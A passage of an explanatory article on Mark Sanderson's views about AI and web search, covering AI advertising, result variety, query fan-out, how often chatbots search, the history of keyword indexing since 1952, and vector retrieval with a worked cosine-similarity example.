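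Advertisers worry that the AI may show an invented claim beside their brand, or summarise their page so well that nobody visits it. Sanderson and colleagues thought that payment by views or clicks might have to change to suit conversations.

The companies went ahead with labelled adverts. Microsoft marked adverts in Copilot's replies with the word "Ad". In May 2024 Google announced a test of adverts within AI Overviews in the United States, in a section marked "sponsored", and by August Perplexity, an AI search company, reportedly planned to sell sponsored follow-up questions. Labels address the concern only if people see them and understand what they cover. The growth in clicks on Google's adverts in 2026 shows that advertising has survived the arrival of AI answers, but some of those clicks may have come from people who mistook an advert for a recommendation.

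The submission suggests a way to find out. Google's and Facebook's parent companies run public advert libraries that show which adverts are running, but not who clicked on them or, in most cases, who saw them. Sanderson and colleagues recommend giving approved researchers that information in a secure environment, with users grouped by age, country and gender and random noise added to protect their privacy. Previously, researchers at ADM+S had to ask volunteers to donate the adverts they saw.

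Sanderson and colleagues doubted that paid search would replace advertising. They thought AI might make advert-free services such as Kagi, which charged between $5 and $25 a month in 2024, more attractive, but that larger companies would copy any advantage except privacy. This seems to conflict with the 2023 article, in which Sanderson and three other colleagues expected a shift towards fees and subscriptions.

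### Varied results

In the submission, Sanderson and colleagues accept that people judge a search engine mainly by whether they can quickly find what they need. But they argue that searchers also value variety, which the industry tends to overlook. Varied results let people learn something they were not looking for, have new ideas, or change their minds. The researchers expect a search engine built only for quick, useful answers to affect creativity, polarisation and productivity.

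How much this matters depends on the search. Someone looking for their bank's login page needs one result, while someone deciding whether to have an operation may need several, including some that disagree. People tend to prefer results that match what they already believe. An AI answer can mention both sides, but the model determines which views are included and how much space each gets.

The ACCC took up the argument in *Digital platform services inquiry*, listing among its key findings the risk that AI answers will reduce the variety of results and make it harder for people to compare sources. It did not measure such a reduction, and it acknowledges that a single result or a small set often serves people best.

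Sanderson made one further public remark about search in 2024, when the ACCC's report came out. He said there was evidence that people increasingly distrust information pushed out by others and want to look for answers themselves (ADM+S, 2024). He did not mention chatbots or say what the evidence was. If he is right, the case for variety is stronger, because people who search out of distrust have particular reason to compare sources. Personalisation is unlikely to give them that variety. An ADM+S project that collected over 350 million search results from 1,000 volunteers found that search engines tailor the results of general queries very little, apart from adjusting them to the user's location.

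## The 2026 comment: search survives, keywords fade

On 26 May 2026, RMIT University published a comment headlined "Is the Google search dead?", in which Sanderson says Google is "very much alive" and search "now plays a partnership role with AI". But he says people no longer need to know the right word to search for, and that "the humble keyword is being replaced" after 70 years as the dominant way to find information.

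Sanderson does not mention a particular event, but Google had redesigned its search page a week earlier. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, published on 19 May, calls the new search box the biggest upgrade in over 25 years. The box expands as the user types, suggests ways to phrase the question, and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as text. Users can also ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview, which takes them into AI Mode. They still get a range of ordinary results. According to Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026), Google wanted the box to better handle the longer, more complicated queries people bring to chatbots.

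### One question, several searches

The partnership Sanderson describes is RAG, in which the AI tool often turns one question into several web searches. Google calls this "query fan-out". Budaraju (2025), in *Google Search*, the company's announcement of AI Mode in Australia, gives the example of someone who wants a walkable Saturday itinerary in Melbourne with lesser-known specialty coffee shops, art galleries and street art. Probably no single page covers all of that. Google does not publish the queries its system writes, but for this request they might be:

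- lesser known specialty coffee shops Melbourne
- art galleries Melbourne open Saturday
- street art Melbourne city centre

The system runs these searches at the same time and collects the results. A language model then selects material from the pages and writes one itinerary. Nikola Todorovic, an engineering director at Google Search, described this process on a company podcast transcribed by Search Engine Journal. He said the retrieval and ranking underneath AI Overviews are still "the old school", with the overview as a feature on top. "Partnership" is therefore a fair description of how Google's product works.

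Some tools search again after reading the first results. If those results mention Hosier Lane, a Melbourne street known for its murals, the next query might be "specialty coffee near Hosier Lane". In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When these tools searched, they averaged between 1.8 queries per prompt (Claude) and 4.6 (Grok). The queries became more specific with each round, as the tools added dates, places and names.

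A person planning the same Saturday by hand would type each query and look through each list of results. They might notice that a page of "hidden" cafés came from a tourism board, and try other words. A user who gets a finished itinerary sees only the system's selection. If the system leaves "lesser known" out of its query, the search will return the city's most famous cafés, and the user may never find out why.

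The user does not choose the search engine either. Reddit and YouTube were leading sources in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but Claude's results did not include them. Users also don't see most of the pages a tool finds. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited about 13% of these pages and Grok less than 2%. Some of the uncited pages probably still shaped the answers. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims were supported only by a page that the tool had retrieved but not cited.

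### How often AI tools search

Sanderson says AI tools "often" search before they answer. An AI Overview always starts from a search, but chatbots vary widely in how often they search. Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek's model on 58%, Grok 4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%.

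Part of the difference comes from the instructions companies give their models. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. That was still more than three times GPT-5.3's 140, so the model itself mattered more than the instructions.

Rates also change quickly. Goodwin reports in *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* that the marketing data company Semrush studied the browsing of a large American panel and found that ChatGPT searched on 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024. The share of sessions with a search varied between 15% and 66.3% during the study and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026, according to MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat*. Amani and colleagues found the opposite trend, with searches becoming more common on all four platforms. The two studies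 followed different users, and OpenAI released several models in the meantime, so neither trend reliably predicts how often the next model will search.

Sanderson was talking about people using chatbots to look things up, so a low overall rate of web searches would not refute him. The marketing firm Graphite counts 48% of all prompts as unrelated to search, and a model can answer some factual questions, such as the capital of France, without the web. In tests in August 2026, Graphite found signs of a search in 58% of ChatGPT's answers to prompts that asked for a comparison.

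Searching does not always seem to improve the answer. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search and reran them with search switched off. Another language model graded the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. GPT-5.3 scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched far more often, scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. The grader agreed with human graders to within one point only 67–77% of the time, but the results suggest that some models search when doing so is unlikely to improve their answers much.

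### Do people still visit search engines?

If AI tools did all the searching, search engines could survive as a service that people rarely opened themselves. So far, people still open them directly. Google reported in May 2026 that queries had reached an all-time high in the previous quarter, and that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users. Google has an interest in reporting growth, but Graphite also found no downward trend in visits to Google or to search engines as a whole. And Goodwin reports that 21.6% of clicks out of ChatGPT lead to Google.

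The sites listed in search results are losing visitors. AdNews' *The clicks are falling, search is over* reports that 150 Australian businesses appeared in Google's results 43% more often over the year to April 2026, while an AI Overview cut clicks on the top result by 58%.

Google's own plans could make the other outcome more likely. In May it announced agents that search continuously in the background and send a message when they find a match, such as a flat that meets a tenant's requirements. The tenant would benefit from hundreds of searches without opening a results page.

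Oleg Zendel had taken a similar view of AI Mode in October 2025. He said on an ADM+S podcast that it "isn't replacing search, it's extending it", because it adds a layer of conversation and keeps the traditional links.

### Seventy years of keywords?

Sanderson dates the keyword to 1952 and says it was meant to spare people the difficulties of library catalogues. In *The History of Information Retrieval Research* (2012), he and Bruce Croft of the University of Massachusetts trace the idea to a January 1952 paper by Mortimer Taube and two co-authors. One co-author, Gull, later published the test in which two groups could not agree on what was relevant.

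Libraries usually filed each item under a subject code, as in the Dewey Decimal system. Taube proposed indexing each item under a handful of single words instead, which he called uniterms. A librarian could file a report on ice in an aircraft's air ducts under "air", "ducts" and "icing" without understanding aeronautics. Each word had its own card listing the numbers of the documents filed under it. To find the report, a searcher pulled the three cards and looked for a number that appeared on all of them.

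Many librarians doubted that anything as simple as uniterms could work. A few years later, Cyril Cleverdon compared them with traditional classification and found them at least as good. Sanderson and Croft write that the result was very surprising and was extensively scrutinized, but proved correct.

To say "first proposed" in 1952 is a slight simplification. Taube had presented his system in 1951, and in 1864 Andrea Crestadoro had suggested indexing Manchester's library books by the words in their titles. But the uniterm cards are recognisably the ancestor of a search engine's index.

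The claim that keywords dominated for 70 years is true of computer search, but the general public has normally searched by keyword for only about 30. In the 1950s, people asked a librarian, as Sanderson and his co-authors wrote in 2023. Commercial search systems used words, but until the early to mid-1990s almost all of them required Boolean queries such as "bereavement AND fare", which return only exact matches, unranked. On the early web, hand-compiled catalogues were enough until search engines began to appear in late 1993.

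### From words to meaning

Keyword indexing had a weakness from the start. By 1956, librarians working with uniterms had noticed that one report might use "air ducts" and another "air intakes" for what could be the same thing. Sparck Jones, in *Retrieval system tests 1958-1978*, writes that in the following decade this crude indexing had "felt inadequacies".

The same problem arises on the web. Suppose a traveller searches for "funeral flight discount", and there are two pages:

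- "Reduced airfares for bereaved passengers"
- "Discount flowers for any funeral"

The airfare page is the right one, but it shares no words with the query. A pure keyword search would miss it and return the flower page, which contains two of the three words.

In vector retrieval, a program turns every text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In a toy example, three numbers could show how strongly a text concerns bereavement, air travel and low prices. The query might be (2, 2, 1), the airfare page (1, 2, 2) and the flower page (2, 0, 1).

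A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Multiply the numbers in matching positions, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the query and the airfare page:

(2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2) / (√(4+4+1) × √(1+4+4)) = 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89

The highest possible score is 1. The flower page scores about 0.75, so the airfare page now comes first. Real systems use hundreds of numbers or more. A model learns these numbers from large amounts of text, and a single number rarely has a meaning as clear as "air travel".

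Sanderson and Croft date the use of vectors in search to the 1960s, but each position in a vector then stood for one word, so two texts with no words in common scored zero for similarity. Latent semantic indexing, published in 1990, shortened the vectors in a way that merged words of similar meaning. Its inventors called their first results "modestly encouraging". Todorovic says that Google was using the language models BERT and MUM to improve its ranking well before generative AI arrived. The move from words to meaning that Sanderson describes therefore began before chatbots, although they have made it more visible.

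Matching exact words still works better when a small difference in spelling matters. Someone searching for pump part 4471-B doesn't want 4471-C, but a vector model may place the two close together because they appear in similar sentences. Similarly, a search for Air Canada's bereavement policy may return another airline's policy because it is the closest match in meaning. Rare surnames, case numbers and error messages cause similar problems. Many search systems therefore run both keyword and vector searches and combine the results.

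### Longer questions, shorter queries

People are typing more. Budaraju says early testers of AI Mode wrote queries nearly three times as long as traditional searches, and Todorovic says the average Google query is getting longer. His podcast host, Martin Splitt, recalled that he used to type "restaurant, vegetarian, Zurich" and now asks in a full sentence which restaurants suit his diet. Neither Budaraju nor Todorovic gives the underlying figures, but data from outside Google are consistent with their claims. Nearly 80% of the prompts in the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied were longer than 20 words, and Semrush found that between 65% and 85% of ChatGPT prompts did not match any standard search keyword.

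The tools then turn these prompts into shorter queries. Almost all the queries they sent to a search engine had fewer than 10 to 15 words, while people typically used two to four in traditional searches. Since the tools also add names, places and dates as they search, their queries look much like a careful human searcher's.

This supports Sanderson's remark that users no longer have to know the right keyword, but not his broader claim that the keyword is being replaced. Users now leave much of the choice of words to the AI tool.

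### Errors and lost links

In the comment, Sanderson does not mention the errors and missing sources that the 2023 article warned about, or the websites that lose visitors to AI answers.

Sanderson's comment on whether search is dead is only four short paragraphs, too little to show that he has changed his mind. In 2025 he was still publishing on the failures of language models, in the study that showed they could be fooled into approving irrelevant pages. He does not appear to have returned to the subject in public since May 2026, and McKay and Spina made RMIT's next comment on it that September.

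His optimism about the technology is not new either. In 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, he and Croft ended their history with Knowledge Navigator, a short film Apple made in 1987. In it, a professor prepares a last-minute lecture by talking to an agent on a tablet computer. The agent understands what he needs and searches for him. They called the film "still a strong exemplar" of how search might develop.
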